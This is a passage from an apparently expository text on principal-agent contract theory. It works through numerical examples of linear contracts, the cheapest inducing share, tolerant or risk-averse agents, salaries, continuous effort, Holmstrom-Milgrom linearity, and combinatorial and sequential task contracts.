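
Under the alternative convention, in which the contract recommends an action and the agent follows the recommendation if no other action is better for him, the principal could get the middle action at a share of 1/2 for a payment of 1. But she does better by recommending the third action at the same share, which leaves her 2 instead of 1. The choice of convention affects which actions a linear contract can induce, but not how much the principal can earn.

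A single-point range causes this problem only when other actions tie with the target. With the smooth cost curve R²/16, each output has only one share that induces it, but the agent strictly prefers that output to every other at that share. At a share of 1/2, for example, an output of 4 gives him a payoff of 1, while outputs of 3 and 5 each give him 15/16.

### Missing the lowest share by a little

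The lowest share is also the one at which a small mistake can do the most harm. For action 3 it is 0.5.

| Share | Agent's choice | Output | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | Action 2 | 4 | 2.04 |
| 0.50 | Action 3 | 6 | 3.00 |
| 0.51 | Action 3 | 6 | 2.94 |

Setting the share one point too low costs the principal 0.96, compared with 0.06 for setting it one point too high. As Høgsgaard (2026) points out in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Linear Contracts*, the principal's payoff is not a continuous function of the share, because a small change can make the agent switch actions.

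The principal's profit can only jump upward as the share rises. Suppose she raises the share from any α to a higher β. Output never falls when the share rises, so she keeps at least (1 − β)R(α), which is only (β − α)R(α) less than before. A small increase therefore never loses her much, but a small decrease can cross a breakpoint and lose her a large part of the output. According to *Harnessing the Continuous Structure* (2024), the problem of learning a good linear contract has led researchers to study functions with this property, called one-sided Lipschitz.

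Misjudging the agent's cost hurts the principal in the same way as misjudging the share. Suppose action 3 really costs the agent 2.1 instead of 2. Its lowest share is then (2.1 − 1)/(6 − 4) = 0.55. If the principal still offers 0.5, the agent gets 0.9 from action 3 and 1 from action 2, so he takes action 2 and she keeps 2 instead of 3. A 5 per cent error in the cost therefore reduces her payoff by a third. If she had offered 0.56 to be safe, he would have taken action 3 and she would have kept 2.64.

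Adding a safety margin of m to the lowest share costs the principal m × R_i, provided that the higher share stays within the range. To choose m, she needs to know how far the agent might stray from his best action.

### Agents who accept a small loss

An action is approximately incentive compatible, with tolerance ε, if the agent loses no more than ε by choosing it instead of his best action:

αR_i − c_i ≥ αR_j − c_j − ε for every other action j.

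Solving for α as before gives a lower floor against each less productive action j:

α ≥ (c_i − c_j − ε)/(R_i − R_j).

With ε = 0.1, the floor that action 2 sets for action 3 falls from 0.5 to (1 − 0.1)/2 = 0.45. At that share the agent gets 0.7 from action 3 and 0.8 from action 2. If he is willing to give up 0.1 and take action 3, the principal pays him 2.7 and keeps 3.3.

Dütting and colleagues give some reasons why the agent might choose the action the principal wants. In practice, agents sometimes give their principals extra effort as a kind of gift. If the principal recommends an action, the agent may also prefer following the recommendation to working out whether another action would pay him slightly more.

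The tolerance can help the principal only where the agent would otherwise earn rent. For action 2, a tolerance of 0.1 lowers the floor to (1 − 0.1)/4 = 0.225. At that share the payment is 0.9 and the cost is 1, so the agent would lose 0.1 by working and could refuse the contract. Dütting and colleagues show that the principal can restore participation by adding a flat payment equal to the tolerance. Here that brings the payment back to 1, the minimum payment for an agent with no tolerance.

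An agent may also stray in a direction the principal dislikes. Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses*, study a principal who wants protection against this. The agent might misread the contract or fail to find his best action, or she might be wrong about what his best action is. They assume that he may take any action less than ε below his best, and that he takes whichever of these is worst for her. To be sure of getting action 3 or something better, she now has to make every less productive action at least ε worse for him, so the sign of ε changes:

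α ≥ (c_i − c_j + ε)/(R_i − R_j).

For action 3 this gives a share of (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55, so the principal pays 3.3 and keeps 2.7. She does not need to deter actions more productive than the target, because she would keep more from them at the same share.

When the same alternative j sets the floor with and without the margin, the margin adds ε × R_i/(R_i − R_j) to the payment. This is 0.1 × 6/2 = 0.3 for action 3 but only 0.1 × 4/4 = 0.1 for action 2. The margin costs more for action 3 because its output is only 2 above its nearest rival's, so a change in the share has little effect on the difference in the agent's pay. Without the risk of mistakes, both actions left the principal 3. With it, she can guarantee herself 2.9 by aiming for action 2 at a share of 0.275, but only 2.7 by aiming for action 3.

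The words "less than" in the definition ensure that a lowest safe share exists, as tie-breaking does in the exact model. At a share of 0.55, action 2 is exactly ε = 0.1 worse for the agent than action 3, so he does not take it, and 0.55 is the lowest safe share. If the definition also included actions exactly ε below his best, every share above 0.55 would be safe but 0.55 itself would not, so there would again be no lowest safe share, only an infimum.

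Bacchiocchi and colleagues also bound how much the principal loses by protecting herself when she can use any contract, linear or not. With outputs and costs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, protection against a tolerance of ε lowers her best payoff by at most 2√ε − ε, which is 0.19 when ε is 0.01. They construct examples with many actions in which the loss comes arbitrarily close to this bound. To be sure of any profit, the principal must make the agent's best action at least ε better for him than doing nothing. He must therefore expect at least ε, which leaves her at most the highest welfare minus ε. In the running example, a share of 0.275 gives the agent exactly 0.1.

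### Repairing a contract with a small share of the output

A contract may make the target action only approximately incentive compatible. At a share of 0.45, for example, an agent who insists on his best action takes action 2, leaving the principal 2.2 instead of the 3.3 she hoped for. She can fix this by giving him a small fraction s of what she would otherwise keep, which raises his share from α to α + s(1 − α). *The Complexity of Contracts*, by Dütting and colleagues, describes this method, which also works for nonlinear contracts.

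To see why, write A_k and P_k for what the agent and the principal get from action k under the original contract. Under the new one they get A_k + sP_k and (1 − s)P_k. Suppose the agent now chooses some action k instead of the target i. Then

A_k + sP_k ≥ A_i + sP_i.

Under the original contract the target was within ε of his best action, so A_k ≤ A_i + ε. Together the two inequalities give

P_k ≥ P_i − ε/s.

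The agent may not choose the target action, but any action he switches to is nearly as good for the principal, who keeps at least (1 − s)(P_i − ε/s).

With s = 0.1, the share in the example rises from 0.45 to 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.505, the agent takes action 3, and the principal keeps 2.97. The formula guarantees her only 0.9 × (3.3 − 1) = 2.07, because it covers the worst case for any list of actions. With s = 0.05, the share rises only to 0.4775, the agent stays at action 2, and the principal keeps 2.09, less than she kept at 0.45.

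The guarantee shows what she has to balance. A larger s gives away more of her payoff, while a smaller s lets the agent move further from what she wants. When no action has an expected output above 1, Dütting and colleagues set s = √ε, which guarantees her

(1 − √ε)P_i − (√ε − ε).

The loss is then at most 2√ε − ε. This matches the bound on the price of protection because Bacchiocchi and colleagues derive that bound by shifting payments towards the output in the same way.

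No repair can avoid a loss altogether, because a tolerant agent is cheaper to employ. Dütting and colleagues prove this with a family of examples. In one, the agent can produce an output of 1 for free or 101 at a cost of about 99.5. If the agent insists on his best action, the principal's best contract leaves her 1. If he will give up about a third of a unit, less than half a per cent of the output, she can keep 4/3. Across the family, her payoff is a third higher however small the tolerance is as a fraction of the output.

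*Regret-Minimizing Contracts* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Marchesi, 2024) shows that the repair also protects against misjudged costs. If the principal's estimate of each cost is off by at most d, her comparison of any two actions is off by at most 2d. The action she expects the agent to choose therefore gives him a payoff within 2d of his true best, so the contract is approximately incentive compatible. If she adds a fraction s of her payoff to the contract, she loses at most 2d/s + s compared with what she expected, again with outputs and costs between 0 and 1. With s = √(2d), this bound is 2√(2d), which is 0.2 for an error of 0.005 in each cost.

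That is a large loss for such a small error, but Bernasconi and colleagues show that the square root is unavoidable. In one of their examples, the agent can produce an output of 1 for certain, or an average output of 0.8 for free. The principal knows that the output of 1 costs him either 0 or 0.02, but not which. If it costs 0.02, the lowest share that induces it is 0.02/(1 − 0.8) = 0.1. She then pays five times the cost, because the share also applies to the 0.8 he would have produced anyway. If she offers nothing and the cost is 0.02, she gets 0.8 when she could have had 0.9. If she offers 0.1 and the cost is 0, she keeps 0.9 when she could have had 1. So she can lose 0.1 because of an uncertainty of 0.02 about the cost, and no other share lowers the most she can lose. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that she would still risk losing at least 0.05 even if she could randomise or let the agent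 choose from a menu of contracts.

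## What the result assumes about salaries, risk and effort

So far the principal has set only the share. The agent has cared only about his average pay and has mostly chosen from a short list of actions. The claim that the lowest share L_i is the cheapest depends more on some of these assumptions than on others.

### Adding a salary

Suppose the principal can also pay a salary s, so that the agent earns s + αy when output is y. The agent's expected payoff from action i becomes s + αR_i − c_i. He gets the salary whatever he does, so it cancels when he compares any two actions, and the range from L_i to U_i stays the same.

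The salary may be negative, which means that the agent pays a fee to take the job. In that case the principal can set

s = c_i − αR_i.

The agent's expected payment then equals his cost, c_i, which leaves him no rent. The principal can do this at every share in the range, so every share costs her the same and the lowest has no advantage. The figures below are for action 3 in the running example, which produces 6 on average and costs the agent 2.

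| Share | Salary | Expected payment | Agent's pay if output is 1 | Agent's pay if output is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | −2.5 | 2 | −1.75 | 2.75 |
| 1 | −4 | 2 | −3 | 3 |

The principal keeps 4 in each case, which is all the welfare that action 3 produces. Without a salary, the most she could keep was 3.

At a share of 1, the agent pays 4 up front and keeps everything he produces. Stole (1993), in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*, calls this selling the enterprise to the agent, and Holmström describes it as renting him the technology. An agent who keeps the whole output chooses the action with the highest welfare on his own, so the principal doesn't have to work out which shares induce it. She only needs to know how much the project is worth to him, so she can set the fee.

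The lowest share still requires the smallest fee. The fee at a share α is αR_i − c_i, the rent the agent would otherwise have earned, which grows with the share. The size of the fee matters when the agent has little money. If he can pay at most 0.5 up front, action 3 costs the principal 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 at a share of 0.5, but 4.5 − 0.5 = 4 at a share of 0.75. If he can pay 1, she can take all his rent at the lowest share, but any higher share would require a larger fee.

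Dütting and colleagues require every payment to be non-negative, partly to exclude solutions like selling the project, which they call trivial but unrealistic. When an output of 0 is possible, the salary therefore cannot be negative. A positive salary of s raises the principal's payment by s without changing the agent's choices. If the agent gets nothing by refusing, the best salary is zero, and the minimum payment is again L_iR_i.

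*The Complexity of Continuous Contract Design over Polymatroids* (2026) proves that, for a project that either succeeds or fails, where failure is worth nothing, some linear contract does at least as well for the principal as any contract with non-negative payments. A contract that pays t_0 for failure and t_1 for success can be replaced with a share equal to t_1 − t_0 divided by the value of success. The agent's payoff from every action falls by t_0, so his best choices don't change, and the principal gains t_0. This replacement works unless the new share is above 1 or below 0. If it is above 1, the principal was not making a profit under the original contract, and if it is below 0, the agent was producing nothing. In both cases, the principal does at least as well with a share of 0.

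When output never falls to 0, the salary can be negative without the agent ever paying the principal. In an example from the previous section, the agent could produce 1 at no cost or 3 at a cost of 4/3, and the principal had to pay 2 for the higher output. If she adds a salary of −2/3 to the share of 2/3, he receives 0 for an output of 1 and 4/3 for an output of 3. This removes his rent, and she keeps 5/3 instead of 1. A firm does much the same when it pays commission only on sales above the level that a salesperson would reach without trying.

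A salary above zero also need not raise the principal's cost if the agent has another job offer. Suppose the other job would leave him 1.5 after his costs. The principal then has to pay at least 3.5 for action 3. She can offer a share of 7/12 and no salary, or a share of 1/2 and a salary of 0.5. Every share from 1/2 to 7/12 costs her the same once she adjusts the salary, so the lowest share is again not the only cheapest one.

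### A risk-averse agent

An agent who buys the project also takes on all its risk. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, describes this as full incentives with no insurance, and a constant wage as the reverse. The standard model of this tradeoff keeps the principal risk neutral and assumes that output is normally distributed. It also assumes that the agent has constant absolute risk aversion r, meaning that the sum he would give up to avoid a particular gamble doesn't depend on his wealth.

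Such an agent gets utility −e^(−rx) from an amount of money x. If x is normal with mean m and variance v, his expected utility is −e^(−r(m − rv/2)), as Georgiadis, in *Module 4*, a set of lecture notes, shows step by step. So he values the gamble as much as a certain payment of m − (r/2)v. Under a contract that pays s + αy, the variance of his pay is α²σ_i², where σ_i² is the variance of output under action i. His payoff from action i is therefore

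s + αR_i − c_i − (r/2)α²σ_i².

The last term is the risk premium, the amount the principal must add to the agent's average pay to compensate him for risk. It grows with the square of the share, because doubling the share doubles every swing in the agent's pay and so quadruples its variance. Normally distributed output can be negative, in which case the agent may owe the principal money, so this model drops limited liability and allows a positive or negative salary.

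If every action has the same variance, the risk premium at a given share is the same for every action. It cancels from the comparisons, just as the salary does, and the range still runs from L_i to U_i. The premium does affect whether the agent accepts the contract, since he now bears risk even if he does no work. The principal sets the salary so that he is just willing to accept, and her expected payment for action i is

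c_i + (r/2)α²σ².

The principal's expected cost rises with the share, so the lowest share in the range is again the cheapest. It now limits the agent's risk, rather than his rent as it did under limited liability. Suppose the three actions in the running example have normally distributed outputs with averages of 0, 4 and 6 and the same variance, with rσ² = 2, so that the risk premium is α². Action 3 then costs the principal 2.25 at a share of 0.5 and 3 at a share of 1. If she sells the project to the agent, which gives him a share of 1, she keeps 3, compared with 3.75 at the lowest share.

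### When actions differ in risk

If the variances differ, the incentive condition for target i against alternative j becomes

α(R_i − R_j) − (r/2)α²(σ_i² − σ_j²) ≥ c_i − c_j.

The left side is no longer linear in α. If the target is riskier than the alternative, the left side is concave, and the shares that satisfy the condition still form an interval. If the target is safer, the left side is convex, and the condition can hold at low and high shares but not in between. So the shares that induce the riskiest action on the list always form an interval, but those that induce a safer action may not.

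Suppose a salesperson can look after existing customers, which produces exactly 1 and costs him nothing, or look for new ones, which produces 2 on average and costs him 3/16. The second action is risky, with rσ² = 2. Leaving out the salary, his payoffs are α from the safe action and 2α − 3/16 − α² from the risky one. The difference in favour of the risky action is

α − 3/16 − α² = (α − 1/4)(3/4 − α),

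which is positive only between 1/4 and 3/4.

| Share | Payoff from safe action | Payoff from risky action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.1875 | Safe |
| 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Tie |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5625 | Risky |
| 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Tie |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8125 | Safe |

The salesperson chooses the safe action at shares up to 1/4 and again from 3/4. At low shares, he gets too little of the extra output to cover the extra cost. At high shares, he would gain from the extra output on average, but the risk is too much for him. (At the two ties, the principal prefers the risky action, and by convention he takes it.)

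Two earlier results therefore fail. A firm that sees the agent choose the safe action at shares of 0.2 and 0.8 cannot conclude that he would choose it at 0.5. Output can also fall as the share rises, and here it drops from 2 to 1 between shares of 0.7 and 0.8.

The lowest share that induces an action is still among the cheapest, whether or not the shares that induce it form an interval, because the principal pays c_i plus a risk premium that never falls as the share rises. For the risky action, the lowest share is 1/4, at which she pays 3/16 + 1/16 = 1/4 and keeps 1.75. At 3/4 she would pay 3/16 + 9/16 = 3/4 and keep 1.25. The safe action has no risk premium, so all the shares that induce it cost her the same once she adjusts the salary.

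### When the agent can choose any level of effort

Now return to a risk-neutral agent with limited liability and no salary, but let him choose any level of effort. Write e for the expected output his effort produces and c(e) for its cost, a smooth convex function, meaning that each extra unit of output costs at least as much as the one before. As in the earlier example with cost R²/16, only one share induces each output, the slope of the cost curve there:

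c′(e) = α.

The principal therefore cannot induce e with a cheaper share, and she pays e × c′(e). If c(e) = e²/2, the share that induces e equals e, so she pays e², which is twice the agent's cost.

*Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* generalises this. Suppose that multiplying output by any k > 0 multiplies the agent's cost by k^d. Then e × c′(e) equals d × c(e), so the principal pays d times the agent's cost, and she chooses her target as if effort cost d times as much as it does. For c(e) = e²/2 she maximises e − e², so she targets an effort of 1/2 and offers a share of 1/2. She keeps 1/4 and the agent's rent is 1/8, for a total of 3/8, whereas an effort of 1 would have produced welfare of 1/2. If the cost is e^d/d, her best share is 1/d. This share is lower for a cubic cost (1/3) than for a quadratic one (1/2), because the agent's effort responds less to the share and the principal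 gains less by raising it.

A range of shares again induces the same output wherever the cost curve has a kink or ends. Suppose producing an output of e costs the salesperson e²/2 up to an output of 1/2. Beyond that he has to work evenings, and the slope of the cost curve jumps from 1/2 to 3/4. Every share from 1/2 to 3/4 then induces an output of 1/2, and the lowest of them is the cheapest. If he cannot produce more than 1/2, every share from 1/2 to 1 induces that output.

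### When the first-order condition is enough

The equation c′(e) = α is a first-order condition, and such conditions don't always identify the agent's best effort. Under a linear contract, this one does whenever the cost curve is convex, because the agent's payoff, αe − c(e), is then concave in e, and any stationary point of a concave function is its maximum. At the lowest and highest possible efforts, the condition becomes an inequality. If effort is measured in, say, hours instead of expected output, the first-order condition is still sufficient when cost is convex and expected output is concave in hours, meaning that each extra hour adds no more output than the one before.

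If the cost curve is not convex, the first-order condition can give efforts that the agent would never choose. Suppose the salesperson has a cost of 1/8 for learning about the product before he can sell anything, plus an effort cost of e²/2. At a share of 0.3, the first-order condition gives e = 0.3, but his payoff would be 0.09 − 0.125 − 0.045 = −0.08, so he does nothing. He is first willing to sell at a share of 1/2, where his output jumps from 0 to 1/2. No share induces an output in between, because the cost curve there lies above the lower convex boundary in the diagram of cost against output.

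A smooth cost curve can cause the same problem. If c(e) = e/2 + e²(1 − e)² and the share is 1/2, the condition holds at e = 1/2. But the agent's payoff there is −1/16, the lowest for any e between 0 and 1, compared with 0 at both e = 0 and e = 1.

For nonlinear contracts, the shortcut needs much stronger assumptions. According to Stole, Mirrlees proposed two conditions in 1976, and William Rogerson correctly proved in 1985 that they are sufficient. The first is that higher output is always stronger evidence of higher effort. The second is that extra effort reduces the chance of falling short of any given output, but at a diminishing rate. Stole finds it hard to think of many distributions that satisfy both. If output is effort plus random noise, the second condition requires larger values of the noise to be more likely than smaller ones, which rules out the normal distribution.

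*New Perspectives in Online Contract Design* (Zuo, 2024) relaxes the requirement of diminishing returns. It lets the chance of reaching a given output rise at an increasing rate with effort, as long as the cost of effort curves upward faster. The agent's payoff is then strictly concave under any contract whose payments are between 0 and 1 and never fall as output rises. Linear contracts don't need these conditions, because the agent's payoff depends on the output distribution only through its average.

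### Why linear pay can be optimal

The contract in the model with a risk-averse agent is linear by assumption, but a linear contract is not the best one possible in that model. Mirrlees showed that the principal can do better by paying a fixed wage unless output falls below a very low cutoff, and then imposing a severe penalty. With normally distributed output, an extremely low result is far more likely after low effort than after high effort. The penalty can therefore be harsh enough to deter low effort while being so rare that a hard-working agent bears almost no risk. By lowering the cutoff and raising the penalty, the principal can get as close as she likes to what she would earn if she could observe his effort.

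Holmström calls this solution extremely unrealistic, but he didn't think the simplicity of linear contracts was reason enough to study them instead. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, found a better reason by letting the agent act many times instead of once. In the simplest version, a salesperson sells one unit or nothing each day. He sees his past sales before deciding how hard to work each day, and the principal pays him at the end based on the whole record. The best contract pays a base amount for each day plus a fixed bonus for each sale. If the base is 20 and the bonus is 15, a salesperson who makes 100 sales in 250 days gets 5,000 + 1,500 = 6,500, whichever days the sales fell on.

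The proof, which Stole sets out in full, relies on the agent's constant absolute risk aversion, which means that giving him an extra certain sum doesn't change how he ranks gambles. If he could get a certain 10 more elsewhere, the principal's best one-day contract would be the same contract plus 10. His earnings up to today are also a certain sum, so the principal's problem is the same each day. Working backwards from the last day, she finds that she should offer the same one-day contract every day, and adding up identical daily contracts gives a linear one.

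If more than two results are possible each day, the best contract is linear in the number of times each result occurs, but not necessarily in total output. The agent may earn a different amount for three days with sales of 50 than for one day with sales of 150 and two with none. Stole notes that applied economists often overlook this. Now suppose the agent adjusts his effort continuously and output follows Brownian motion, drifting up and down in small random steps. If the principal can observe only total profit, the best contract is then linear in profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that she can solve the problem as if the agent chose the mean of a normal distribution once and she could offer only linear contracts.

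The result depends on several assumptions:

- The agent has constant absolute risk aversion, and his cost of effort is equivalent to a loss of money.
- Every period offers the same opportunities, and chance events in one period don't affect the next.
- The agent sees his results as he goes along. If he had to choose all his effort at the start, Mirrlees's penalty contract would beat the linear one again.
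- The agent controls the average rate of output but not how much it fluctuates.

The last assumption excludes choices like the one between existing and new customers. *Moral Hazard in Dynamic Risk Management* (2014) studies an agent who also chooses how to expose the output to several sources of risk. With constant absolute risk aversion, the optimal contract is still linear, but it depends on output, on how much output fluctuated along the way, and on how closely output moved with any sources of risk that the contract can refer to. In numerical examples, a principal who bases pay on output alone can lose a significant amount.

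Gibbons considers the assumptions quite strong and thinks the model is more valuable for what it implies about gaming. Under a nonlinear contract, the reward for the next sale depends on how many sales the agent has already made. A salesperson with a monthly target may stop trying once he reaches it, or hold back orders for next month if he is sure to miss it. Gibbons cites studies that found this behavior under sales quotas and under executive bonuses with floors and ceilings. Under a linear contract, the agent earns the same for every sale, so he gains nothing from moving one to another month.

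### The standard share

Holmstrom and Milgrom's result lets economists use the simple model with one choice of effort and one share. Let the cost of effort be ke²/2, where a larger k means that the cost rises faster. The agent chooses e = α/k. The principal sets the salary so that he is just willing to accept, and therefore keeps the output minus his cost and the risk premium:

α/k − α²/(2k) − (r/2)α²σ².

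The derivative with respect to α is 1/k − α/k − rασ², which is zero when

α = 1/(1 + rkσ²).

The share is lower when the agent is more risk averse, when output is noisier, or when the cost of effort rises more steeply. If the agent is risk neutral or output has no noise, the share is 1, and the principal sells the project to the agent.

If k = 1 and rσ² = 1, the share is 1/2 and the principal keeps 1/4, just as with the risk-neutral agent with limited liability and a cost of e²/2. The risk-neutral agent earns a rent of 1/8, whereas the risk-averse agent earns no rent because the 1/8 only compensates him for risk. In both cases, the remaining 1/8 of the possible welfare of 1/2 is lost because the agent works half as hard as would be best.

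The principal can offer a larger share if she can filter out some of the noise in the agent's output. For example, sales in a neighbouring territory may rise and fall with the same market conditions, so she can adjust the agent's pay for them. Stole shows that the best share is then 1/(1 + rkσ²(1 − ρ²)), where ρ is the correlation between the neighbouring sales and the noise in the agent's output. With ρ = 0.8 in the example above, the share rises from 0.5 to about 0.74.

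## Choosing the target: single actions, bundles of actions and teams

Suppose again that the agent is risk-neutral, has limited liability, receives no salary and chooses from a list of actions. To decide which action to aim for, the principal compares what she keeps at the lowest share that induces each one, (1 − L_i)R_i, and picks the largest amount. In the running example, actions 2 and 3 tie at 3, so shares of 1/4 and 1/2 are both optimal.

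### The principal's payoff at each share

Her payoff plotted against the share has a sawtooth shape. In the running example, it is 0 until the share reaches 1/4, where the agent starts making the usual calls and her payoff jumps to 3. It then falls towards 2 as the share approaches 1/2, jumps back to 3 when he switches to careful preparation, and falls to 0 at a share of 1. Every peak is at a breakpoint, or at a share of 0 if the free action produces something, so Dütting and colleagues check only those shares.

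When the principal moves from the lowest share for action i to the lowest share for a more productive action k, she gains her part of the extra output, (1 − L_k)(R_k − R_i). She loses (L_k − L_i)R_i, because she pays the higher share on the output she was already getting. Between actions 2 and 3 the gain is 1/2 × 2 = 1 and the loss is 1/4 × 4 = 1, so they tie. If careful preparation (action 3) cost the agent 1.9 instead of 2, its lowest share would be 0.45 and the principal would keep 3.3 instead of 3, so she would aim for action 3.

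The principal can't stop at the first breakpoint where her profit falls, because it may rise again at a later one. Suppose the agent's actions have outputs of 0, 4, 5 and 20 and costs of 0, 1, 1.5 and 13.5. The breakpoints are 1/4, 1/2 and 0.8, and her profits there are 3, 2.5 and 4. The best share is therefore 0.8, even though she keeps only a fifth of the output.

For a list of n actions, she can find the best share as follows:

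1. Delete any action that costs at least as much as another and produces no more. (Of two identical actions, keep one.)
2. Sort the remaining actions by output. Their costs then rise in the same order.
3. Start the envelope with the first action, whose range begins at 0. For each later action, find the share at which it ties with the last action on the envelope. If this is above the share where that last action's range begins, add the new action. If not, delete the last action and compare the new one with the action before it.
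4. Ignore any range that begins above 1. For the others, calculate (1 − L_i)R_i and choose the largest.

In the earlier example with outputs of 1, 3 and 6, the action with output 3 first joins the envelope at a share of 1/2. It then drops out because the action with output 6 ties with it at a lower share, 1/3. That leaves one breakpoint at 2/5, where the agent switches from output 1 to output 6 and the principal keeps 3.6, compared with 1 at a share of 0.

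Each comparison in step 3 either adds an action or deletes one. A list of 1,000 actions therefore needs fewer than 2,000 comparisons, although it contains almost 500,000 pairs.

### An agent who can combine tasks

Many jobs consist of several tasks, and the agent decides which to do. *Combinatorial Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent who can do any subset of n tasks on a project that succeeds or fails. Success is worth 1 to the principal and failure 0, so the expected output R(S) of a bundle of tasks S is the probability that the project succeeds when the agent does those tasks. The cost of a bundle is the sum of the costs of its tasks. As noted earlier, a linear contract is optimal for the principal when a project can only succeed or fail.

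Each bundle is one action in the earlier sense, with its own line in the envelope diagram, so the theory of the lowest share still holds. But 20 tasks give more than a million bundles, too many for the principal to sort.

The agent's own problem looks like shopping. He chooses the bundle with the highest αR(S) − c(S). Dividing by α doesn't change which bundle is best, so he also maximises

R(S) − the sum of c_i/α over the tasks in S.

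The agent chooses the same bundle as a shopper who values each bundle S at R(S) and pays a price of c_i/α for each task i. Economists who study auctions call finding the best bundle at given prices a demand query. Raising the share α lowers all the prices in the same proportion.

Feldman gives an example with three tasks that raise the chance of success by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 and cost 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. Because the contributions add up, the agent decides on each task separately and takes it once the share reaches its cost divided by its contribution, which gives breakpoints at 1/3, 1/2 and 0.8. At a share of 1/2, the tasks' prices (cost divided by share) are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8. The agent takes the first task, rejects the third and is indifferent about the second, which he takes by convention.

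| Lowest share | Tasks | Chance of success | Cost | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| 1/2 | 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.20 |

The best share is 1/2, which induces the first two tasks. All three tasks would produce more welfare (0.4 instead of 0.3), but to induce the third, the principal would have to pay a share of 0.8 on the other two as well.

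### Finding the breakpoints without listing the bundles

The recursive search described earlier needs only the agent's best bundle at one share at a time. In the three-task example, he does nothing at a share of 0 and everything at a share of 1, and he is indifferent between these two bundles at a share of 0.6/1 = 0.6. At that share he prefers doing only tasks 1 and 2 to either bundle, so the search splits into shares below 0.6 and shares above it.

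At a share of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, the agent is indifferent between doing tasks 1 and 2 and doing all three. No other bundle is better for the agent at that share, so 0.8 is a breakpoint. At 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, the agent is indifferent between doing nothing and doing tasks 1 and 2, but prefers task 1 alone, so 0.4 is not a breakpoint. Comparing task 1 with each of those two options gives the breakpoints 1/3 and 1/2.

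The search checked the agent's choice at seven shares. Feldman traces the method to work by Eisner and Severance in 1976. In general, it needs at most 2k + 1 checks to find k breakpoints. The principal can therefore find the best share quickly if she can work out the agent's best bundle at a given share and there aren't too many breakpoints. Both conditions depend on how the tasks combine.

Dütting and colleagues prove that both conditions hold when the tasks are gross substitutes, meaning that raising the prices of some tasks never makes the agent drop a task whose price hasn't changed. Two ways of reaching the same customers can be gross substitutes, but two tasks that are useless without each other cannot. With gross substitutes, the agent can easily find his best bundle with a greedy method, adding whichever task gains him most at the current prices until no task helps.

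In another of Feldman's examples, three tasks cost 0.0125, 0.0375 and 0.125, and alone they succeed with probability 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Tasks 1 and 2 together succeed with probability only 0.55, tasks 1 and 3 with 0.5, tasks 2 and 3 with 0.75, and all three with 0.8.

| Lowest share | Tasks | Chance of success | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2375 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
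| 0.25 | 1 and 2 | 0.55 | 0.4125 |
| 0.5 | 1, 2 and 3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The agent takes up task 1 at a share of 0.05, drops it at 0.1 and takes it up again at 0.25. As the share rises, he never returns to a bundle he has left, but he can return to a task he has dropped, as part of a different bundle.

To prove that gross substitutes have few breakpoints, rank the tasks from 1 for the cheapest to n for the most expensive, and add up the ranks in the agent's bundle. At each breakpoint he either adds one task or replaces a task with a more expensive one, so the total rises by at least 1. (If several ties fall on the same share, a tiny change in the costs separates them.) The total can't exceed 1 + 2 + … + n, so there are at most n(n + 1)/2 breakpoints. In the table above, the totals are 1, 2, 3 and 6. For 20 tasks, the limit is 210.

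The search is also short when tasks reinforce each other, meaning each adds more output to a larger bundle. Feldman shows that the agent's bundle then only grows as the share rises, so there are at most n breakpoints.

### When the search becomes too long

The number of breakpoints can become very large for the broader class of functions with diminishing returns, in which a task never adds more to a larger bundle than to a smaller one. Dütting and colleagues construct a case in which every non-empty bundle is the agent's best choice at some share, so 20 tasks give 1,048,575 breakpoints.

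Dütting and colleagues also prove that finding the best share is NP-hard when the tasks' contributions add up until the total reaches a cap. A fast method for all such cases would therefore give a fast method for every problem in the large class called NP. This result is stronger than showing that the list of breakpoints can be long, which rules out only checking them all as a fast method.

A small example shows why. Suppose three tasks are worth 3, 5 and 6, each costs the agent one hundredth of its worth, and total output can't exceed 10. At a share of 0.01, the agent is indifferent among all bundles that stay within the cap. By convention he takes the most productive one, which produces 9 and leaves the principal 8.91. To reach 10, she must get him to take the tasks worth 5 and 6, which requires a share of 0.02. She then keeps 9.8, so 0.02 is the best share.

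If the 6 is changed to a 7, the tasks worth 3 and 7 reach the cap exactly, a share of 0.01 induces them, and she keeps 9.9. To know which share is better, she has to know whether some of the numbers add up to exactly 10. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard when there are many numbers. There are never more than two breakpoints here, so the only difficulty is working out what the agent would do.

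If the principal can learn what the agent would choose at any share, she can get close to her best payoff. Dütting and colleagues have her try the shares 1 − 0.95, 1 − 0.95², 1 − 0.95³ and so on. At each step, the fraction of output she keeps falls by 5 per cent. One of these shares gives her at least 95 per cent of her best payoff, because rounding the best share up to the next one on the list doesn't lower the agent's output and cuts the fraction she keeps by at most 5 per cent.

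In the first three-task example, the next share above 1/2 is about 0.512, which leaves the principal 0.244 instead of 0.25. If every probability and cost is a multiple of 2^−20 (about a millionth), 271 shares are enough. Feldman reports that finding the exact optimum can take exponentially many demand queries when actions have diminishing returns.

### Tasks done one after another

So far the agent has chosen his whole bundle in advance. A recruiter, however, interviews one candidate, sees how good she is and then decides whether to interview another. Ezra, Feldman and Schlesinger (2024) study an agent who pays for each attempt and hands over the best result at the end. Their paper, *Sequential Contracts*, is an early version of the paper on sequential actions cited above.

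They show that his problem is the same as Pandora's Box, a search problem that Martin Weitzman solved in the 1970s. For each possible attempt i, with uncertain result X_i, the agent calculates a reservation value z_i from

E[max(αX_i − z_i, 0)] = c_i.

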